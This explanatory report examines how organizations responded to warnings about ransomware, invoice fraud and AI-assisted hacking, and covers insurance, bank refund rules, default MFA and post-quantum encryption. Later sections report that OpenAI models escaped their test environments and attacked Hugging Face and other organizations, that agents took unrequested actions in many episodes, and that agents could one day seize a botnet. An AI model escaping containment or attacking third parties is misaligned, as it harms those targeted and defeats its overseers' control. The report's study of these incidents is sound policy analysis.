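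Competition also weakens the conditions insurers set. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares cyber insurers, which struggled to agree on minimum standards, with kidnapping insurers, which share norms for protecting clients and negotiating ransoms. An insurer that asks for more than its rivals may lose the customer, so conditions are probably strictest when cover is scarce, as it was in 2021. Lower premiums may also be too small a reward for a small firm. The Geneva Association notes that saving $10,000 on a policy is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

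### Settings that start switched on

Google had encouraged people to use two-step verification, its name for MFA, for several years before 2021, according to Fortune (2021). In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021, Google began enrolling people automatically.

By February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and required it for over 2 million YouTube creators. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts, but the comparison behind that figure is less clear. 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing enrolled accounts with "those not enrolled", while Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* describes a drop among the enrolled users and notes that Google did not say how many accounts were compromised. Google also enrolled only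 accounts that were already set up for two-step verification, and their owners may have been more careful than average.

Still, this is better evidence than 23andMe's experience, where the few people with MFA had chosen it themselves. The 50% is far below the 99.9% in Microsoft's research, perhaps because Google already challenged logins that looked suspicious. But an imperfect default can prevent far more break-ins than a perfect defence that few people choose. A perfect defence adopted by 0.2% of customers, the share who chose MFA at 23andMe, would prevent about 0.2% of break-ins, while one that works half the time and covers everyone would prevent 50%.

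Microsoft did something similar for organizations, which matters more for BEC. From October 2019 it turned on MFA by default for new business customers. In May 2022 Alex Weinert, who ran identity security there, wrote that these customers had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's business customers overall. New customers are probably smaller and have fewer old systems, which would explain part of the difference. But the default gave these companies' mailboxes some protection even if nobody there had read the FBI's notices.

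### Disclosure rules

In 2003 California became the first American state to require organizations to tell people when a breach exposed their data, and by 2018 every state had such a law. The laws let victims protect themselves and make a breach more embarrassing and expensive for organizations. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted these laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

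Since December 2023 the SEC has also required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding for themselves that it is material, meaning important to investors.

Britain offers a more direct test, because one regulator used both publicity and liability on the same banks. It targeted authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. This includes fake invoices, but also romance scams and sales of goods that never arrive. In October 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator began to publish figures on how much APP fraud the largest banking groups let through and how much they refunded. A year later it made banks refund victims.

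Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that publishing banks' figures had little effect. Banks used them mainly to compare themselves with one another, and there was no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly.

### Changes to the payment system

Britain's largest banks began checking payees' names in 2020, under a scheme called Confirmation of Payee. The payer enters a name, and the bank reports whether it matches the account. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, free of charge, before a customer sends a transfer in euros.

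The check would have helped the clerk in the earlier fake-supplier example, but it is still a warning that the payer can ignore. A criminal can tell the clerk in advance that the new account is in the name of a parent company. The EU rules also let business customers opt out when they submit many payments together, which is how many accounts departments pay their suppliers.

In Britain, losses to APP fraud were about £456 million in 2019 and £460 million in 2023, so the name checks didn't visibly lower the total. The checks don't help a victim who is willing to pay a stranger. Losses to invoice fraud, in which the payer knows who is supposed to get the money, fell from about £114 million to £50 million, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. That is what one would expect if the checks worked, but many banks also signed a voluntary code on refunds in 2019, which may explain part of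 the fall. Fraud totals for 2026, the first full year of the European checks, won't be available until 2027.

The refund rule took effect on 7 October 2024. Banks and other payment firms must refund eligible victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. Making the receiving firm pay was the bigger change, because a bank that let a criminal open an account had seldom paid for the stolen money that passed through it.

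| UK consumer APP fraud | 2023 | First year of the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lost per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Frontier estimated that the annual value of these scams was about 21%, or £73 million, below its 2023 level. One firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" and had led its chief executive to order a review of its controls. The firm began to hold back risky payments and watch incoming ones more closely, and its losses were about half its forecast.

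The rule may not explain all of the fall in losses. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reported that in the first half of 2024, before the rule began, losses were already 18% lower than a year earlier. Frontier argues that banks had time to prepare because the regulator had settled the policy in December 2023. Frontier also found the largest falls at the firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule. That is consistent with the rule's incentive, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

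Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose by an estimated £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net reduction would be only about £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that the rule added to firms' other costs. Frontier thinks its own estimate is conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. Both effects are plausible, but the data can't show which is larger.

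Frontier's figures show that the monthly number of scam payments fell by about 4,900. The Payment Systems Regulator announced that the number of scams had fallen "by nearly 35,000", but it seems to have confused the fall with the new monthly level. Frontier's results also contradict, at least for the first year, critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026), who say the rule pays for scams without stopping them.

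The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so most companies that fall for BEC still bear their own losses. Business accounts reported about £76 million in APP losses in 2025. Companies may benefit indirectly, because once a bank closes an account used for fraud, they can't send money to it either.

### Banning or reporting ransom payments

On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) also promises compulsory reporting by medium and large businesses. Neither measure is law yet, and the government plans to include both in its National Security Bill. According to Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure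 orgs* (2026), the ban would also cover extortion that involves only stolen data, and penalties would include fines.

The plan is weaker than earlier versions, in which officials wanted every victim to report an attack and get a licence before paying (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Now only medium and large organizations would have to report, within 72 hours of discovering the attack and again after 28 days. Victims outside the ban could pay first and disclose the payment afterwards.

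Supporters of a ban argue that police can't reach gangs based in places such as Russia, but a government can cut off some of their money. Jamie MacColl of RUSI told an event covered by TechInformed that the Home Office believed "we can't arrest our way out of the problem". There is also an economic argument, similar to Ross Anderson's about banks, that each payment helps fund attacks on others, a cost that the victim who pays doesn't bear. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) modeled organizations' decisions about backups and payments as a game and found a large gap between what they choose separately and what would be best for all of them together.

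Public support for the ban looks strong but is hard to measure. The UK government's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of consultation respondents backed it and 23% opposed it. Support was 82% among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, to which the ban would apply. Only 233 people and organizations responded, and they chose to take part.

Opponents doubt that criminals would notice a ban on ransom payments. MacColl, Mott and Ellis (2025), in *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, reported on a workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some argued that most attackers take whatever victims they can find, and that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world's total, according to Zorz. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered, so attackers often couldn't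 tell who was barred from paying. A RUSI commentary raises the opposite concern, that criminals might notice the ban and turn to businesses outside it, such as a local grocer with nobody to help it recover.

The hardest case for a ban on ransom payments is a hospital without a usable backup. It could lose its records permanently unless its attackers gave it the decryption key for free, as the HSE's attackers did.

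North Carolina banned ransom payments by state and local government in November 2021, as Nelson Mullins' *Not in My Backyard* describes, and Florida followed in July 2022. A North Carolina official told The Record that the law takes the decision "off the table", so that responders can concentrate on recovery. That helps after an attack. Beforehand, a ban makes backups more valuable only to managers who think an attack is likely, and the managers who most need a push to prepare don't think so.

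Compulsory reporting is less ambitious than a ban, and the case for it is stronger. A government can't tell whether a ban or any other measure has worked unless it knows how many organizations are attacked and how many pay.

### Did police or criminals cause the fall in ransom payments?

Payments fell in both 2024 and 2025, as described earlier, but better defences aren't the only possible cause. Police also disrupted two of the largest gangs, BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. These operations don't appear to have reduced the number of attacks, though. The RUSI commentary *Ransomware* notes that the number of victims named on gangs' websites had doubled since 2022, and that claimed attacks were still rising in 2025.

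Police may also have reduced payments by giving later victims a reason to doubt a gang's promise to delete stolen data. When British investigators took over LockBit's servers, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid.

The payment rate also depends on what criminals do. If gangs only steal data, victims can still use their files and have less reason to pay, so the rate can fall even if nobody's backups have improved. Gangs that exaggerate their attacks also lower the measured rate.

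The timing doesn't clearly support the idea that insurers' requirements reduced ransomware payments. Payments passed $1 billion in 2023, two years after insurers made MFA a condition of cover. The requirements may have needed time to spread, but the fall in payments is weak evidence for any single cause. The British bank figures are stronger evidence, because Frontier could compare firms that the rule affected a lot with firms it affected less.

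### Who had to believe the warning?

| What changed | From | Who had to take the threat seriously | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official advice | 2013 for ransomware, 2015 for BEC | The organization | Half of CISA's direct notifications led to a fix |
| An attack of its own | Varies | Nobody beforehand | Quick changes at 23andMe and the SEC's nine companies |
| Insurers' conditions | 2021 | The insurer | 76% in one survey spent more in order to apply |
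| MFA by default | 2019 at Microsoft, 2021 at Google | The software company | Half as many compromised Google accounts |
| Breach disclosure laws | 2003 | Organizations that feared publicity | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |
| Payee name checks | 2020 in Britain, 2025 in the euro area | The person paying | British invoice fraud more than halved |
| Refunds by banks | 2024 | The regulator | About 21% less consumer fraud |
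| Ban on ransom payments | Not yet law in Britain | The organization, if it is to prepare | None yet in Britain |

The pressures that made organizations act even when they doubted the warnings still depended on someone else believing them. In each case, that was a body that either faced the losses of thousands of organizations or accounts or could make someone else bear them. One hospital might go ten years without a serious attack and conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, but an insurer with thousands of customers sees many attacks every year.

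The defences were mostly ones that officials and researchers had recommended all along. Insurers asked for MFA and sound backups, and banks checked that money was going to the right person. The earlier advice was largely right, and the later measures gave people a reason to follow it.

But organizations that act without believing the warnings may do only what somebody checks. For example, a company that wants cyber insurance might install MFA only where the insurer asks about it.

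These measures also came late because they depend on past losses. Insurers tightened their conditions after paying ransomware claims, and Britain made banks refund victims after years of losses in the hundreds of millions of pounds. An insurer that read Young and Yung's paper in 1996 would have had no ransomware claims to base a price on.

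## How are organizations responding to warnings about AI-assisted attacks?

In February 2018, 26 researchers published a long forecast of how people could use AI to attack others, though they knew of no publicly documented case at the time. Like Young and Yung's paper, it gave insurers no basis for setting a price. Warnings about AI-assisted attacks have since become much more specific, and several come from companies that build AI. One of the 26 researchers, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, which held back its newest model in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking.

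### What did the warnings predict?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked about five years ahead. Fraudsters have always had to choose between sending the same crude email to a million people and researching one person to write something convincing, which works better but takes skilled work. They reasoned that if AI does the research and the writing, a convincing email takes little more work than a crude one. More criminals could then send convincing emails, including to victims who weren't worth the trouble before. The attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues also expected criminals to clone voices, find software flaws automatically and use software to talk to ransomware victims.

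The four main recommendations dealt with matters such as closer work between policymakers and AI researchers, so even an IT manager at a hospital that believed the warnings had little to act on and no new defenses to install.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then issued two forecasts for organizations. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years. It called a rise in the volume and impact of attacks "almost certain", which means a probability of at least 95% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. The NCSC expected novices to gain most, mainly through better phishing. It also expected skilled groups to sell AI tools to other criminals, extending the commoditization that ransomware-as-a-service began. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, focused on software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting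 newly published flaws within days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that time further.

| Forecast | Made in | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and cloned voices | 2018 | Correct. The FBI reports both |
| AI will probably add to ransomware | January 2024 | Hard to judge. Claimed attacks rose, but nobody has measured AI's part |
| The most important change will be in finding and exploiting flaws | May 2025 | Correct within a year |
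| Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" before 2027 | May 2025 | In doubt |

The last forecast is in doubt because Anthropic's restricted model completed two simulated multi-stage attacks from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. Attacking a simulated network is easier than attacking a company that defends itself, so the NCSC may still be right. But anyone who read "unlikely" as "won't happen" was ignoring a chance of about three in ten, which is higher than the 17% chance that was enough to justify a cheap defence earlier in this account.

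### How big was the jump in April 2026?

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. A company that calls its own product alarmingly capable is also advertising it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than its rivals at finding flaws.

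The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, as separate skills. On an index combining about fifteen exploit tests, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they were looking at an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

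The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so organizations were also searching much harder. A better test is curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Mythos Preview's main advantages may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

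Schneier's flat denial also goes too far. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search, but probably not ten times more.

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similarly mixed verdict. Their report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could do real damage to well-defended systems.

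Few organizations needed to settle this argument before acting. A better tool for building exploits helps attackers most against systems whose owners haven't installed published fixes. In May, Anthropic advised defenders to patch faster, use MFA and safer default settings, and keep good logs, and noted that none of this advice was new.

### Nine weeks' head start

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to 11 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others. The aim was for them to find flaws in their own software before criminals had a comparable tool. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

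In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, this time including power, water and healthcare. Even so, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. About 200 had them, or at most one in a thousand. The choice of partners partly makes up for this, because a flaw fixed in Windows is fixed for everybody who installs the update. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that a "digital divide" would open between systems that kept pace and a larger number that didn't.

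The head start lasted only nine weeks from the April announcement. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model of this class. A week later it released one for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. England's hospitals had a similar head start before WannaCry, which came eight weeks after the first alert about the Windows fix.

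The US government later issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The suspension didn't last, since Anthropic released successors to both in November.

### More flaws than people can fix

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing them takes people, especially in open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Outside security firms first reproduce each flaw and assess its severity, then report it to the maintainers, who have to write a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

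Openwall (2026), a site for security professionals, preserved the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic could fairly say that few flaws had been patched because the reports were new, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation no longer held by November. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, still had no known patch more than five months later. The true share must be higher, because some of the patches surely fixed flaws disclosed after that date.

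Known patches can understate how well maintainers responded, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports were wrong. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 245 withdrawn findings on Anthropic's public list in late summer (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Even if all 245 belonged to the May group, fewer than half of the rest of that group could have had a known patch by November.

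Garrity also found that the published figures don't agree. The dashboard showed 421 patches by maintainers, while the detailed list showed 202. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, some of the backlog can safely wait, much as some of the WordPress operators in the notification trials had good reasons to leave their sites unchanged.

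Companies that repair their own code seem to move faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic sells that tool, and nobody outside the company has checked the number, but the difference in speed is consistent with the trials, in which most of the people who fixed flaws were already looking after their systems.

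### When the patch causes the damage

A patch protects only those who install it, and installing it quickly can disrupt their systems. In May Anthropic told organizations to spend less time testing patches. In November, after the US National Security Agency (NSA) patched PHP, a common programming language, it lost normal use of its internal classified network for about three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, quoted the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that some systems did not "come back up when you patch them as expected". Officials denied that a cyberattack was involved.

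Matishak (2026) pointed out in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that nobody had said whether a person or an AI system found the flaw, so the outage is a weak example of AI's effects. It is still a good example of how hasty patching can disrupt even a technically strong organization.

The NSA may still have been right to hurry. Ireland's health service needed four months to recover from ransomware, about 40 times as long as the NSA's outage. By that rough comparison, an organization could tolerate dozens of bad patches to avoid one successful attack. Hospitals have more reason to try a patch on a few machines first, because a three-day outage can hurt patients. But the few weeks of testing that were defensible in March 2017 are now too long for any flaw that attackers can exploit within days.

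### The August letter, banks and governments

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter on cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarized it as a warning that organizations have only months to prepare. In the letter itself, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and wrote of a "limited window", but did not estimate when it would close.

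The letter's signatories asked every organization to treat security with the urgency of a live incident, fix its worst weaknesses and verify the fixes. England's health authorities had not taken that last step before WannaCry. The signatories also asked governments to pay for defences at essential services that lack the money. But the letter sets no deadline, and signatories don't have to report what they did.

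OpenAI's list of roughly 130 signatories includes banks such as Citi, Capital One and BBVA, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, and the insurance firms Marsh and Zurich. Many of the rest sell AI or security products. The list includes no hospitals or water treatment plants, which were the signatories' main examples of organizations at risk.

At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is one case from a company with a product to promote, but it shows a bank intervening at the point in a business email compromise where banks used to send the money on. In January 2026, the FBI launched Operation Winter Shield with a list of actions that organizations should take.

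### How ready do organizations say they are?

PwC, the consulting firm that reviewed the attack on Ireland's health service, surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat. That question concerns criminals tampering with a company's own AI rather than using AI to break in.

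In PwC's survey, 84% of the security and finance leaders expected their cyber budgets to grow. But only 39% of the leaders asked about plans for keeping critical operations running during an attack or restoring them afterwards had fully formalized them, and nearly a quarter weren't developing formal plans. Ireland's hospitals went back to pen and paper in 2021 because the health service had assumed its computers would keep working. PwC also signed the August letter and sells advice on these plans.

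ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found that 71% of organizations had run no exercise for an AI-related incident, 30% had not begun to work on their response, and 3% had mature written procedures (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The article doesn't give the number of respondents.

The 71% is probably less alarming than it sounds. ISACA's definition covers AI-enabled phishing and fraud, but also employees who misuse AI tools and data that leaks through them. A company that has rehearsed its response to a ransomware attack has also practised most of what it would need for one that uses AI. The 39% is therefore a better sign of how organizations would cope with an AI-assisted attack, although it is older.

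In both surveys, organizations reported their own readiness, and English hospital trusts overestimated theirs before WannaCry. Respondents may also count an untested document as a plan. The true figures for working plans and useful exercises are therefore probably lower than reported.

### How much harm has the FBI recorded?

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related complaints. The FBI received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of reported losses.

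Infosecurity Magazine gives no figure for how much of the AI-related losses came from BEC. Even if all of them did, they would make up about 29% of the $3.05 billion that BEC victims reported, so victims' complaints recorded no link to AI for at least 71% of BEC losses. The real AI-related share must be much smaller than 29%, because the AI-related cases also include romance scams and people who used invented identities to get remote jobs.

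That doesn't prove that AI was absent. A victim may notice a strange voice on a call but can hardly tell whether AI wrote a fluent email, and the NCSC had warned that AI would remove the spelling mistakes that used to help people spot phishing. Also, a complaint "related to" AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the fraud work. With only one year of figures, there is no trend to compare with the forecasts.

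A finance director doesn't have to wait for better data on AI-assisted attacks, because calling the supplier's known number to check an invoice works whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Encryption: a warning with decades of notice

The longest-running warning in this field is about encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles, could break the public-key cryptography that most secure communication relies on. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough yet.

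Institutions have prepared more methodically for the threat quantum computers pose to encryption than they did for ransomware. The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacement methods in 2016, tested the candidates in public and issued its first three standards in August 2024. That November it proposed to stop approving the old methods after 2035. In March 2025 the NCSC told British organizations to find out where they use vulnerable encryption by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

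A spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, so waiting for one to appear before switching to quantum-resistant encryption would be a mistake. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's way to judge the deadline is to add the years the data must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 7 years to switch, the hospital is already late unless quantum computers are at least 27 years away. The loss of privacy would be permanent, as it was for 23andMe's customers.

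Organizations have had one respectable reason to delay adopting the new methods, which is that they are young and might fail. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's three standards. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than any previously known method. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm doesn't break those two standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

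In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record reported in December 2026 that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". An organization could take the officials' advice as a reason to hurry and the other news that week as a reason to delay.

Software can use an old encryption method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. Google turned on such a combination by default in Chrome in 2024, which protected many people who were unaware of the threat from quantum computers. NIST also planned for the possibility that lattice-based methods would be broken. One of its first standards relies on different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose a backup for the main encryption method.

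Hospitals, factories and banks have a harder job with old equipment that can't take new software, just as MRI scanners couldn't be moved off Windows XP. They also can't examine a discovery that officials keep secret, so they have to decide how far to trust the officials. Whatever they decide, the encryption inventory that the NCSC wants by 2028 is worth doing, because an organization can't replace a method that fails if it doesn't know where it uses encryption.

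## Does the cybercrime record predict the response to other warnings about AI?

Warnings about AI-assisted crime go to the same organizations as the older warnings and ask for nearly the same defences. The record of ransomware, BEC and credential stuffing should therefore predict the response to them fairly well. Other warnings about AI concern problems that a hospital or an accounts department can't fix. The most serious is loss of control, in which an AI system does things its developers don't want and they can't stop it. Applying the record to these warnings takes an argument by analogy:

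1. Institutions acted late on the three cybercrimes.
2. The causes of the delay were general and would operate in other fields.
3. The same causes are present for warnings about AI.
4. Institutions will therefore act late again.

Some organizations acted late, such as the companies that were still paying altered invoices without phoning to check years after the FBI advised it. Managers who put off thinking about ransomware in 1996 did not act late, and neither did the 17 companies that New York's attorney general contacted in 2022. The record supports only the claim that many organizations put off following cheap, specific advice until somebody gave them another reason to act. The three crimes are a biased sample of the attacks people warned about, so they can suggest how late organizations would respond if a warning about AI is right, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

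The causes of the slow response to cybercrime look general. Losses fell on other people, nobody was responsible for the problem, and defence cost money before it brought any benefit. Anderson found the first of these causes in banking, and Turner found that scattered information contributed to the Aberfan disaster. But one cause doesn't apply to AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models, whereas hundreds of thousands of organizations had to defend themselves against ransomware separately.

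### Who gives the warning?

Those few companies also issue many of the warnings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies and democratic governments would then agree on limits on the speed of development, and finally seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

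Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned the motives of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointing out that the company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everybody's speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found the warning too mild and complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

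Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Warnings from employees are harder to dismiss as marketing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and they added no safeguards. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several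 other organizations. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had complained about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

This closely resembles the cybercrime cases. The warning was specific and reached people who could act, but they put a release date first. Hindsight makes the executives look worse, though, because reporters learned of the emails after the attack, and nobody has published how many similar complaints were not followed by one.

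An AI developer can act on its own warning, as Anthropic did when it held back its model in April 2026, whereas the FBI couldn't make a company phone its supplier. But competition discourages developers from acting. A developer that pauses may lose its lead, while a company that phones its suppliers loses nothing to rivals that don't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This competitive pressure makes delay more likely, and the cybercrime record has no close equivalent to it.

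### How long before everybody has it?

Ransomware-as-a-service took several years to spread widely. AI capabilities become cheap in less time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI models falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold for two mathematics tests, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

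Suppose a task costs a criminal $10,000 in computing today. At Epoch AI's rate, it would cost about $770 in a year and less than $5 in three years. If the price fell 5-fold a year, it would cost $80 after three years. Companies were still losing millions to fake suppliers three years after the FBI told them to call a known number. If organizations responded as slowly to a new AI capability, most would be unprepared when almost anyone could afford to use it.

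However, cheap computing removes only one of a criminal's costs. Most of the trade in criminal components that van Wegberg and colleagues measured was in ways to turn stolen data into money, and a cheaper AI model helps less with that.

Downloadable models matter more than price, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If that lag holds, by spring 2027 a home computer could run a model comparable to the one Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The lag may differ for hacking, because Epoch AI measured it mostly with tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

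### Small losses, large losses and none at all

Business email compromise has many thousands of victims, who lose about $120,000 each on average. Insurers and regulators came to act because they could count many such losses, each large enough to hurt the victim. Until 2026, by contrast, there were almost no known incidents of people losing control of an AI system.

*AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Almost all seem to have done little or no damage, so the count doesn't show how likely a disastrous episode is. Typical cyber incidents were likewise a poor guide to the rare, very expensive ones.

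People can learn from a harmless episode that a danger is real or, as with the space shuttle's damaged seals, that it is tolerable. Amodei worries about the second reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which he wrote is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for that period, which ends in September 2027. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, sceptics can fairly criticise his forecasting, but they won't have shown that the danger was imaginary, just as a quiet 2006 didn't show that ransomware was harmless.

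Losses from such an attack would fall mostly on other people, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so a developer has too little reason to prevent them. Courts might make the developer bear some of the loss. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) expects the newspaper's headline about the ignored warnings to be the first exhibit if anybody sues OpenAI over the attacks.

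Insurance could do the same, but insurers usually set prices from past claims. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that they don't have to. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants them to price the most severe AI risks in the same way. This is a good answer to the objection that insurers can't price what has never happened. But the price would depend heavily on the chosen scenario, and the American terrorism insurance programme itself dates from 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks.

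### Will there be time to adjust?

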